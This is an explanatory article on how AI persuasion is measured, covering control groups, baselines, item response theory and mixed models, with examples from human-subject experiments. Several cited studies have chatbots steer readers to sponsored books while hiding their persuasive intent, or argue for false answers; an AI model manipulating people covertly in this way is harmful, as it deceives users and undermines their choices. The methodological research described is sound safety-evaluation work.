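# Accounting for variation in human susceptibility when measuring AI persuasion

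## What a persuasion score measures

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what a person believes or does. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour by communicating in a way that appeals to how they make decisions. This definition covers both open argument from evidence and manipulation, which works covertly, for example through deception.

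Researchers measure persuasion with experiments on people, and they usually sum up the result in one number, for example that a chatbot won over 61% of participants or moved average opinion by 13 points. That number depends on the chatbot, but also on who took part, what the researchers asked, and what they compared the chatbot with.

The *persuader* is the AI system or human who tries to change someone's belief or behaviour, and the *persuadee* is that person. An *item* is the single question, claim, policy issue or request that the attempt is about, such as whether the minimum wage should rise or whether to give money to a charity.

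### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a large experiment of the usual design. Each persuadee first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI system instructed to argue for the proposal, with a human who had the same goal, or, in the control group, with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive text conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards, all the persuadees rated the proposal again.

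The researchers use a control group to estimate a *treatment effect*, which is the difference between the outcome with the persuasion attempt and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. But random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so the control group's average answer estimates what the other persuadees would have answered, on average, if no one had tried to persuade them.

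When the outcome is a rating, the usual score is the *attitude shift*, the change in average agreement on the 0 to 100 scale, in percentage points, compared with the control group. Suppose the persuadees who talked to the AI go from an average of 40 to an average of 55, while the control group drifts from 40 to 42. The attitude shift is 13 points, because 2 of the 15 would have happened anyway. In practice researchers rarely subtract averages by hand. They fit a regression, which in its simplest form is

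second rating = constant + b × first rating + issue + condition + error

where the "condition" term is the treatment effect. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise, since most of the variation in people's second answers comes from where they started. Hackenburg and colleagues used a fuller version, with added terms for the individual persuader, the individual persuadee and the number of conversations the persuadee had already had.

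In the first study, ordinary crowd workers shifted persuadees' attitudes by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points. The AI systems shifted them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters.

Random assignment keeps groups comparable only as long as people stay in the study. If people annoyed by the AI quit before the second rating, the AI would look more persuasive than it was. In the first study, about 5% of persuadees left after being matched with a partner, and the rate differed somewhat between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated how much the dropouts could have distorted the result in the worst case, and found that the AI was still more persuasive than humans.

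The timing of the second rating matters a lot more. When the researchers surveyed persuadees again five to ten months later, the attitude shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. Both figures are correct measures of how persuasive the AI was, so a reader's impression depends heavily on which one they see.

The other common score is the *success rate*, the share of attempts after which the persuadee adopts the persuader's position or does what the persuader asked. Among persuadees who started out opposed to the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The 13-point average shift and the 48% success rate describe the same AI systems in the same series of experiments. The same conversations can produce both kinds of score, but neither can be calculated from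 the other. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that about one person in eight crossed the entire scale while the rest didn't move. A success rate counts someone who moves from 49 to 51 but not someone who moves from 5 to 45.

Persuasion scores are harder to compare when they measure something other than attitudes. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let persuadees donate any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, where a point is a penny per person. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared automated tests, in which another language model usually plays the persuadee. The scores from these tests include success rates, changes in stance, wins against a rival text and average dollars donated. We can't tell which of two persuaders is better by comparing their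 scores from different tests.

### Why a success rate needs a baseline

A raw success rate includes people whom the persuader didn't influence. Some may change their answers because they answered carelessly the first time or because they reconsider when they see the question again. Others would have done what the persuader wanted without any prompting.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a large online catalogue. Without telling the participants, the researchers had randomly marked one in five books as "sponsored". Someone who chose blindly would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so 20% is the baseline for any success rate. This baseline is right because the books were marked at random. If the sponsors had all been publishers of bestsellers, many readers would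 have chosen their books without an AI's help.

Participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which is statistically hard to distinguish from chance. The rate was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade.

The most informative comparison is between the two chatbots, because they shared an interface and differed in whether they were instructed to persuade. The treatment effect was 34.4 percentage points. Of the people who used the persuasive chatbot, 61% chose a sponsored book, but more than two in five of those would have chosen one anyway, assuming the sales talk put nobody off. The study cannot identify those people. Salvi and colleagues did not ask participants for a first choice before the conversation,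 so the evidence consists entirely of differences between groups.

Leaving out the baseline also distorts comparisons between persuaders. In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, and 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, about two thirds of the rate for the open chatbot. After subtracting the neutral chatbot's rate, the effect of the stealthy chatbot was 13.8 percentage points, about two fifths of the open chatbot's 34.4.

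The size of a treatment effect therefore depends on what the comparison group did, and researchers make quite different choices here:

- In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the comparison group watched a video on an unrelated topic. The difference between the groups includes anything that comes from chatting with a bot at all.
- Control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with the AI about travel. Half of that study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so the mere experience of using one could plausibly have changed people's views, and the travel chat takes that out.
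- For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the control group recorded a short statement of their own opinions. This subtracts the effect of thinking the issue through.

A neutral conversation about the item itself is a risky control condition. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) points out that a chatbot instructed to stay neutral can still shift people's preferences after a short exchange. A comparison with a control group that had such a conversation would miss some of the influence that the study set out to measure. The study's control group instead read AI-written text on the same screen and could not reply to it.

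A baseline matters even more when the AI argues against whatever the persuadee said first, as it did in the political benchmark. Some people pick a side partly by accident, because of a hasty click or a passing mood. If asked again, they will tend to answer closer to the middle, which is the direction the AI is pushing. Without a comparison group, the persuasion score includes this shift as if the AI had caused it.

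### Who relies on these scores

AI developers use persuasion tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the company's rules for severe risks, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google then releases the model externally only after an internal review judges the remaining risk acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory, and the framework does not quantify "substantially".

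That version of the framework dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes an assessment against the manipulation threshold and a section on testing by outsiders. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

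A footnote defines the word "additional" in Google's threshold as relative to a world without generative AI. That world would still have many human canvassers, advertisers and fraudsters, so a control group that just makes small talk does not represent it. Comparisons with human persuaders come closer, and they give smaller effects. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect was about 13 points relative to a non-political chat and 4.6 points relative to an elite debater. The second figure is more relevant if the AI would replace a skilled human, and the first if it would reach someone no human would have contacted.

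Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models undertake to check them for several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues still described the code this way in a paper completed after August 2026. They warn anyone using test results for such checks that they scored refusals as zero, so a model that could manipulate people but declined to do so looked unpersuasive. That score may be right for a regulator who wants to know how a model will behave as sold, but it is wrong for judging what a criminal could do after getting round the refusals.

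Governments also produce such scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, funded the work by Hackenburg and colleagues and employs several of them. The team was still collecting follow-up data in September 2026. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, one of the institute's researchers presented findings from nearly 100,000 participants. The speaker described the treatment effect in everyday language, defining influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have.

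### One AI, two scores

A good control group removes the changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't account for some people being easier to persuade than others, or some items being easier to persuade people on. An invented example shows how much these differences can change a score.

Imagine that there are two types of people and two items, and that without the AI nobody would change their answer, so the baseline is zero. The AI's success rates are:

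| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Type A people | 80% | 40% |
| Type B people | 40% | 10% |

One research team recruits a sample that is three quarters type A, asks only about the easy item, and reports a success rate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Another team has a sample that is one quarter type A, asks only about the hard item, and reports 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%. Both teams tested the same AI, but it looks highly persuasive in the first study and weak in the second. Neither team made a mistake, and larger samples would only have made each more certain of its own figure.

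Because we know all four cells of the table, we can work out where the gap comes from. The first team's score would have dropped from 70% to 50% if it had kept its easy item but recruited the other team's sample, and from 70% to 32.5% if it had kept its own sample but used the hard item. In this example, the choice of item matters more than the choice of people. The two drops, of 20 and 37.5 points, add up to more than the actual gap of 52.5 points because the effect of switching items depends on who is answering.

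Rankings of AIs can go wrong in the same way. A second AI that is exactly half as persuasive as the first in every cell of the table would score 35% if the first team tested it. That is double the first AI's score with the second team, so anyone comparing the two published figures would wrongly conclude that the second AI is the greater risk.

Readers of real studies do not have the table. They have only two percentages, which are not enough to work out the four cells. Researchers also don't know in advance which people are type A. They have to infer how easily someone is moved from that person's responses to several items, and how hard an item is from many people's responses. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that came out of educational testing, is designed for this.

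## A model that separates people, questions and persuaders

### Log-odds and the Rasch model

In the table above, the AI's success rate is 40 percentage points lower on the hard item for type A people and 30 points lower for type B, so no single figure describes how much harder that item is.

We get a single figure if we switch from percentages to odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, because there are four successes for every failure. A rate of 40% means odds of 2/3, and 10% means odds of 1/9. Going from the easy item to the hard one divides the odds by six for both types, and going from type A to type B also divides them by six on either item.

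Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, which turns these divisions into subtractions. The result is the *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 88% has log-odds of 2, while 27% has log-odds of −1 and 12% has log-odds of −2. However large or small the log-odds get, the probability stays between 0 and 100%. Adding one unit of log-odds changes the probability less near the ends of that range. It raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a success rate of 95% only to 98%.

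The simplest model in item response theory uses this scale. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960 for educational tests:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the person − difficulty of the question

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Each person has one ability for the whole test and each question has one difficulty for everybody. We can therefore predict how a person would do on a question they never saw, as long as other people answered it.

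In the persuasion version, susceptibility takes the place of ability and item resistance takes the place of difficulty. An exam has no persuader, so we also need a term for that:

log-odds of success = susceptibility of person p + strength of persuader m − resistance of item i

Suppose the persuader's strength is 1. Two people have susceptibilities of +0.5 and −0.5, and two items have resistances of 0 and 2. The model then gives these log-odds and success rates:

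| | Item with resistance 0 | Item with resistance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with susceptibility +0.5 | 1.5, or 82% | −0.5, or 38% |
| Person with susceptibility −0.5 | 0.5, or 62% | −1.5, or 18% |

One study could report 82% and another 18% for the same AI, even though its strength is 1 in both. An AI with a strength of 2 would score 92% and 62% with the first person and 82% and 38% with the second.

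The model only works if a better persuader gains the same amount of log-odds in every cell, which might not be true. The second imaginary AI in the last section had half the first one's success rate in every cell. A fall from 80% to 40% is a drop of 1.8 in log-odds, but a fall from 10% to 5% is a drop of only 0.7, so no single strength value describes the second AI.

Items can also differ in how much the person matters. The two-parameter model gives each item a *discrimination* as well as a resistance:

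log-odds of success = discrimination of item i × susceptibility of person p + strength of persuader m − resistance of item i

On the item with resistance 0, a discrimination of 2 would widen the gap between our two people's chances, from 82% and 62% to 88% and 50%. With a discrimination of 0, everyone would have the same 73% chance. A negative discrimination would mean that the people who are easiest to move on other items are the hardest to move on this one.

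### The average person and the average over people

A success rate from such a model is easy to misread because the chance of persuading a person of average susceptibility can differ from the share of the population persuaded. Suppose the log-odds of success are 1.5 for a person of average susceptibility, and that susceptibility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. The AI then has an 82% chance of persuading the average person but persuades only about 75% of the population.

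For example, a person of average susceptibility has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. Someone one standard deviation less susceptible has log-odds of 0, or 50%, and someone one standard deviation more susceptible has log-odds of 3, or 95%. The mean of the three probabilities is about 76%, lower than the average person's 82%, because the less susceptible person is 32 points below the average person and the more susceptible one is only 13 points above.

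On a hard item, the share of the population that gives in is instead higher than the average person's chance of giving in. If the average person has log-odds of −1.5, their chance is 18%, but about 25% of the population gives in. Someone worried about a manipulative AI would want the second figure, because it is the share of people actually affected.

The same gap can make two correct analyses look inconsistent. Comparing overall success rates would give log-odds of about 1.1 for the 75%, while a model with a term for each person would give 1.5.

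### An early application to arguments

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, fitted both kinds of model to people's responses to arguments. As far as they knew, nobody had applied item response theory to persuasion before. They treated an argument and its author together as the item, so their models do not separate the persuader from the question.

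They used three datasets:

- For 975 New York Times editorials, three liberals and three conservatives from a pool of 24 reviewers had rated whether each piece challenged their view, reinforced it or had no effect. Any effect counted as success.
- On the website debate.org, 1,131 users had voted on 6,320 debates. Success meant giving more points to a particular side.
- Advocacy groups had emailed 63,795 people in 7,067 campaigns, asking them for example to contact their legislator. Success meant doing what the email asked.

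Kornilova and colleagues used the Rasch model for the editorials, their smallest dataset, and the two-parameter model for the other two. They calculated each argument's resistance from features such as emotional tone, word choice and the organisation behind an email, rather than estimating it separately for every argument. Using these features let them predict responses to arguments that were new to the model.

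The best version of the model correctly predicted 75% of responses to the editorials, compared with 66% for a baseline that used only each reviewer's past responses. For the emails, the figures were 78% and 71%. For the debates, the model reached 63%, where guessing would get 50%. When the researchers removed the term for an argument's general appeal, accuracy fell to 60% for the debates and 75% for the emails. These modest gains suggest that the person and the argument each need their own terms.

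It is less clear that the person term measured susceptibility. In the debates, it separated liberals from conservatives, even though the model had no data on their political affiliations. But a liberal who votes for the liberal side of a debate may not have changed their mind. The emails have a similar problem, because a committed activist might have called their legislator without receiving an email.

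The researchers also left out anyone who acted on fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the emails. That makes sense for prediction, but it removes the people at both ends of the range.

### Adding a control condition

To tell susceptibility apart from a general readiness to change one's answer, the model needs two terms for each person and two for each item:

log-odds of switching to the persuader's answer = changeability of person p + changeability of item i + T × (susceptibility of person p + strength of persuader m − resistance of item i)

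T is 1 when someone tries to persuade the person and 0 in the control condition. *Changeability* means the tendency to switch when nobody is arguing for it, for example through carelessness or second thoughts. The terms in the bracket add up to the treatment effect in log-odds, so a total of 0 now means that persuasion makes no difference.

Two people might both switch answers half the time after talking to an AI. If the first also switches half the time without the AI, the AI has no effect on them. If the second switches only 12% of the time without it, the AI raises their log-odds of switching from −2 to 0, which is a large effect. A model without a control condition includes only the two 50% rates, so it gives both people the same susceptibility. The same error would occur with items. A confusing question, on which people often change their answers even without the AI, would look like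 one on which they are easy to persuade.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured the baseline directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. A control group that took a quiz of ten two-choice questions alone got 70% right. Accuracy was 82% when an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. So most people who gave the right answer after the AI recommended it would have given it anyway.

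In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used an assumption in place of a control group. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. The researchers assumed that someone with confidence c, from 0 to 1, would switch answers by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, so a person who was completely unsure would switch half the time and a person who was certain never would. The assumption is reasonable, but people who say they are certain do sometimes reconsider.

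Because the assumed baselines differ between experiments, whether the AI had the same effect on confident people as on unsure ones, or a much larger one, depends on the scale used. In the first experiment, the final conversation was about a question on which the participant was unsure, and the AI succeeded 79% of the time against a baseline of 40%. In the third, it was about a question the participant had answered correctly and confidently, and the AI succeeded 42% of the time against a baseline of about 3%. Both differences are 39 percentage points, but in log-odds the effect is roughly 1.7 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the third.

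### Mixed models for ratings

When the outcome is a rating from 0 to 100, researchers can add the terms up directly in points:

second rating = constant + b × first rating + person p + item i + T × (average effect + susceptibility of person p + strength of persuader m − resistance of item i) + error

The terms inside the bracket are now measured in points, and susceptibility, strength and resistance are deviations from their averages. In this model, the effect on the average person equals the average effect over people because the model doesn't apply a nonlinear transformation to the scale.

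This becomes a *linear mixed model* when some terms are *fixed effects* and others are *random effects*. A fixed effect is a separate number for each group, such as one for each of ten policy issues. With a random effect, researchers treat the people or items in the study as draws from a larger population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimate its standard deviation. Each person's estimate then moves towards the average, and moves further when there is less data on them. This keeps one lucky conversation from producing a very high estimate of someone's talent.

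In the regression by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuader and persuadee terms are random effects and the ten issues are fixed effects. The persuadee term is the plain "person p" in the equation, outside the bracket. It allows some people to give higher second ratings than others, whoever they talked to, and keeps the model from treating several conversations with one person as independent evidence. It does not measure how strongly that person responds to persuasion, which would require a *random slope*, a treatment effect that differs from person to person.

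They did examine variation between persuaders in detail. Within each class of human persuaders, individuals differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. For the elite debaters, the estimated standard deviation was exactly zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. The debaters may still have differed in skill, but each had only about 18 conversations, so the differences may have been too small to distinguish from noise.

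The same thing can happen with items. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of labels that disclose a chatbot's persuasive intent, used a random effect for the policy issue. In its models of reactions such as anger and counterarguing, the standard deviation between issues was estimated at 0.08 or exactly zero. Even if this figure were well estimated, it would describe only how much the average answer differs between issues, and the label could still work better on some issues than on others.

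Some researchers use linear models for yes-or-no outcomes too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses them for actions such as signing petitions, so the effects are in percentage points, which are easy to read. Its checks include a logistic model, which works in log-odds, and fits that each leave out one issue. The second check can show whether the result depends on a single issue, but it doesn't estimate how much issues vary.

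### What the data must contain

Even a correctly specified model can contain quantities that the data can't determine. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the data could determine its value, given enough observations.

The data can't determine the model's zero point, because adding 1 to every person's susceptibility and every item's resistance leaves all the predictions the same. The usual solution is to fix the averages by convention, such as setting average susceptibility to zero. A susceptibility of +0.5 then means 0.5 above the average of the people in that study. We can't compare it with +0.5 in another study unless something links the two studies, such as shared items.

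Different persuaders also have to argue about some of the same items. If one AI argues only about taxes and another only about immigration, the first may do better because it is a stronger persuader or because people are easier to persuade about taxes. Collecting more data of this kind would not separate the two explanations. The same problem arises when the AIs talk to different people, unless people are randomly assigned to AIs.

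Measuring susceptibility itself requires several conversations per person. In the earlier example, the AI succeeds 75% of the time because people's susceptibility varies widely. If each person has only one conversation, the results look exactly like those from a population in which everyone has the same 75% chance. If each person had a second conversation on an equally resistant item, about 61% of the varied population would give in both times, compared with about 56% if everyone were alike. Ratings pose a similar problem, because a single large shift could come from a susceptible person or from an ordinary person's noisy answer.

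In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), each participant discussed a single randomly assigned issue. This design is sound for measuring average effects, but the data cannot show whether a person who shifted their view on one issue would also have done so on another.

Several conversations per person still leave a lot of noise. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants went along with Claude on 10% to 100% of the ten questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even if everyone had been equally susceptible, chance and differences in which questions they got would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 points. The remaining variation reflects both susceptibility and knowledge, because someone who knows the answers will agree with a persuader more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The participants who talked to Claude did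 so on every question, so there is no record of how each of them would have done alone.

Question difficulty is also hard to estimate when persuasion rarely fails. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI with a perfect record of advice persuaded 95% of the people it talked to in the final conversation. Only about two of the 40 held out, which was too few, so the researchers had to drop the question term from that test.

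### Treatment effects that differ by item

Education and medical researchers have worked out how to combine item response theory with randomised experiments. They start from *explanatory item response models*, which use characteristics of people and items to explain responses. Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson brought these models together in a 2004 book. According to *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with the Explanatory Item Response Model* (Gilbert, 2023), researchers had historically used them for description and not to estimate causal effects. Adding random assignment as an explanatory variable lets researchers use them to measure treatment effects.

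The next step is to let the effect differ between items. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) did this in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, using 24 trials of this common class of antidepressants with 5,313 patients. The items were 17 symptoms. On average, the drugs lowered the log-odds of a worse symptom rating by 0.20. The standard deviation of the effect across symptoms was 0.18, almost as large as the average.

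Allowing for this variation nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052, about as much as losing three quarters of the patients would. The extra uncertainty comes from treating the 17 symptoms on the scale as a sample of those researchers could have asked about, since a different sample would have given a different average. For a new symptom of a similar kind, the model predicted an effect between −0.58 and +0.17, so the drugs might make it worse.

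The same applies to persuasion, with policy issues in place of symptoms. When an AI's effect varies between issues, recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise for the issues in the study, but improves an estimate for political issues in general much less.

An average can also hide effects completely. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found that a reading programme for about 8,000 pupils affected results on individual test questions, although its average effect was null.

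Ignoring differences between questions can also create false differences between people. Struggling pupils will get most of the hard questions wrong regardless, so their scores depend mainly on the easy ones. If a reading programme helps mostly with easy questions, struggling pupils' total scores can rise the most, even though the programme works equally well for everyone on any given question. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues showed in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that researchers cannot use total scores to distinguish this from a programme that suits some pupils better. In the reading trial they analysed, the apparent differences in the programme's effect by prior ability came from the questions. A persuasion study could similarly conclude that stubborn people respond strongly to an AI when the AI is just good at arguing the easy issues.

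In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials, totalling 5.8 million responses. So the method is practical at a much larger scale than most persuasion experiments require.

Persuasion researchers have an advantage over these trials. A patient takes either the drug or the placebo for all 17 symptoms, so researchers can't see how the same patient would have done in the other group. A participant in a persuasion study can discuss one issue with a persuasive AI and have a control conversation before rating another issue. With enough such pairs, researchers could estimate how much the treatment effect varies between people.

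### What AI persuasion studies have fitted

No AI persuasion experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted the full model, which has separate terms, for each person and each item, for how much answers change without persuasion and how much persuasion changes them.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) may come closest to such a model. Its final sample had 1,523 participants and 6,072 participant-topic pairs. It used a logistic model with a random effect for each respondent and a fixed effect for each proposal, which is essentially a Rasch model with extra explanatory variables. But the respondent term describes a general tendency to end up on the side the AI argued for, and the model has no term for how strongly each individual responds to the AI's advocacy.

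The other studies with repeated conversations each include some of the parts:

| Study | Conversations per person | Terms for people | Terms for items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitude studies | About 4 on average | General level only | One fixed effect per issue |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | About 4 | General level only | One fixed effect per proposal |
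| Jones and colleagues | 5, but most planned tests use only the last | None in those tests | Random effect for the question's general level |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | One average score per person | None in the main tests |

These choices make sense because the researchers mostly wanted to know whether an AI persuades people better than humans do, or under what conditions it succeeds. An average effect is enough for that, but not for predicting how persuasive the same AI would be with other people and other questions.

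### Reasons to doubt the model

The model gives each person a single susceptibility, but a person's susceptibility may vary with the topic and the method of persuasion. Someone might be easily persuaded about physics puzzles but not at all about politics, or respond to statistics but not to flattery. The software would still produce a number for that person, as it did for the debate.org users, whose numbers turned out to reflect their politics.

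Susceptibility may also depend mostly on the combination of person and question. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were harder to persuade on questions where they were more confident. When the researchers pooled the experiments, the predicted success rate against people who had the right answer was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. A person's confidence can vary from question to question, so their susceptibility may too.

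Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest something similar. They tested whether any of 14 characteristics of persuadees changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders. After correction for the number of tests, only the person's initial attitude to the issue and how much they knew about it did. Both depend on the issue as well as the person. This evidence is only indirect, because it concerns the gap between AI and human persuaders rather than susceptibility itself.

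Researchers can add measured variables, such as confidence, to the statistical model. They can also add a term for each person on each *group* of items, such as health claims or tax policy. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used such a term for 17 language models that marked pupils' answers, because a language model might be unusually good at marking answers to one question. When they fitted the statistical model to each half of the data separately, the two sets of estimates of the graders' ability had a correlation above 0.99. The estimates of the answers' difficulty, which rested on eight or nine graders in each half, had a correlation of about 0.79.

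In a persuasion study, the estimates for individual people would be the least precise, because each person has time for only a few conversations. Most designs could not estimate a separate term for each combination of person and item, because each person usually discusses an item only once, so the term would be indistinguishable from noise.

Giving each person more conversations creates another problem, because people learn from them. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the rate at which people went along with Claude fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the rate for human persuaders stayed flat. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four conversations, the success rate of an AI that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35% among people who disagreed with it, while the rate for an AI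 that was always right rose from 80% to 95%. A model with one fixed susceptibility per person would average over these changes. Including the order of the conversations helps, but the model has to let the trend differ between persuaders.

Such models can also give biased estimates of the average effect. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tests an item response model that assumes the same treatment effect for everyone. When the simulated effect varied between people, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the model's estimates of the average became substantially biased, even though the true average had not changed. A model that lets the effect vary might avoid this error, but it still relies on assumptions about the shape of the variation. The simple difference between the treatment and control groups doesn't need those assumptions, so it remains the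 safer estimate of the average effect on the people and items in the study.

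## How the choice of questions changes the result

The average effect in a study applies to the items the researchers chose. If another team tests the same AI on different items and gets a smaller effect, saying that its questions were harder doesn't fully explain the difference, because a question can be difficult in at least three ways, and each affects the persuasion score differently.

### Three meanings of difficulty

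Persuasion researchers can measure how hard a factual question is by having people answer it alone and seeing how many get it right. Jones and colleagues did this with 90 students and 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got 47% right on average, about what guessing would give, but accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%.

A score of 19% on a two-choice question means that most people share the same wrong intuition. In this question, a person in a canoe in a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. The water level goes down, but about four in five students thought it would go up. An AI that argues for "down" has about four in five people to win over, while one that argues for "up" has only about one in five. Unaided accuracy measures how many people initially disagree with the persuader, but not how hard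 each of them is to persuade.

How easily a person is persuaded depends partly on how confident they are in their first answer, which varies with both the person and the question. In the first experiment, the researchers chose opening questions that participants felt sure about and a final question that they felt unsure about. Average confidence was 91% on the opening questions and 21% on the final one. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. When people said they were at least 90% sure, they were wrong 45% of the time.

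Sometimes participants choose the item themselves. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which participants named a conspiracy theory and a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk them out of it. The paper's analysis of the transcripts found that resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory. Because each person chose only one theory, we can't tell from the data whether these people are stubborn in general or picked theories that are hard to give up.

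The third kind of difficulty is how hard the persuader's position is to defend. In one of the 30 questions, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and people have to work out when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, because one more doubling fills the jar. When Jones and colleagues told the AI to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. This question produced almost half of all the AI's concessions, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none. Among people who disagreed with the AI at the start, it succeeded 8% of the time when it conceded and 71% when it didn't.

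The true answer isn't always the easier one to defend. Another question was whether 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, but the AI was more successful when it argued that it doesn't.

How easy a position is to defend also depends on who is defending it. GPT-4.5, the AI in the first three experiments, conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer, even excluding six questions that the researchers later dropped. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. Human persuaders arguing for a false answer in the final conversation succeeded 43% of the time if they had chosen that answer beforehand and 26% if they hadn't.

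The third experiment suggests that this difficulty comes from having to argue for an answer, not from how plausible the answer sounds. Instead of a conversation, some participants got a one-line hint that gave no reasons. Among people who never learned the right answers, hints changed minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false. In conversations, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones.

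### The same questions, chosen differently

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five questions from this pool with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record: depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

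The researchers changed how they picked the final question:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People persuaded | 123 students | 128 students | 420 students | 263 adults recruited online |
| Advisor | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a hint | GPT-5 or another participant |
| Learned the right answers | Yes | No | About half did | Yes |
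| Final question | One they were unsure about | One they were unsure about | The one they were most confidently right about | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly |
| Average confidence in the first answer | 21% | 23% | 95% | 90% |
| AI's success in the final conversation | 79% | 89% | 42% | About 71% |

Across the first two experiments, the AI succeeded in 84% of final conversations, twice the rate in the third. However, these averages cover different mixtures of groups. The third experiment had no advisor that was right half the time, for example. A fairer comparison matches people by the advisor's track record and by whether they learned the right answers:

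| | Unsure of the final answer (experiments 1 and 2) | Confidently right (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor always right so far, answers revealed | 95% | 67% |
| Advisor always wrong so far, answers revealed | 61% | 21% |
| Advisor always right so far, answers not revealed | 90% | 38% |
| Advisor always wrong so far, answers not revealed | 89% | 48% |

Success was lower in every row, by between 28 and 52 percentage points, so the difference doesn't come from the mixture of groups.

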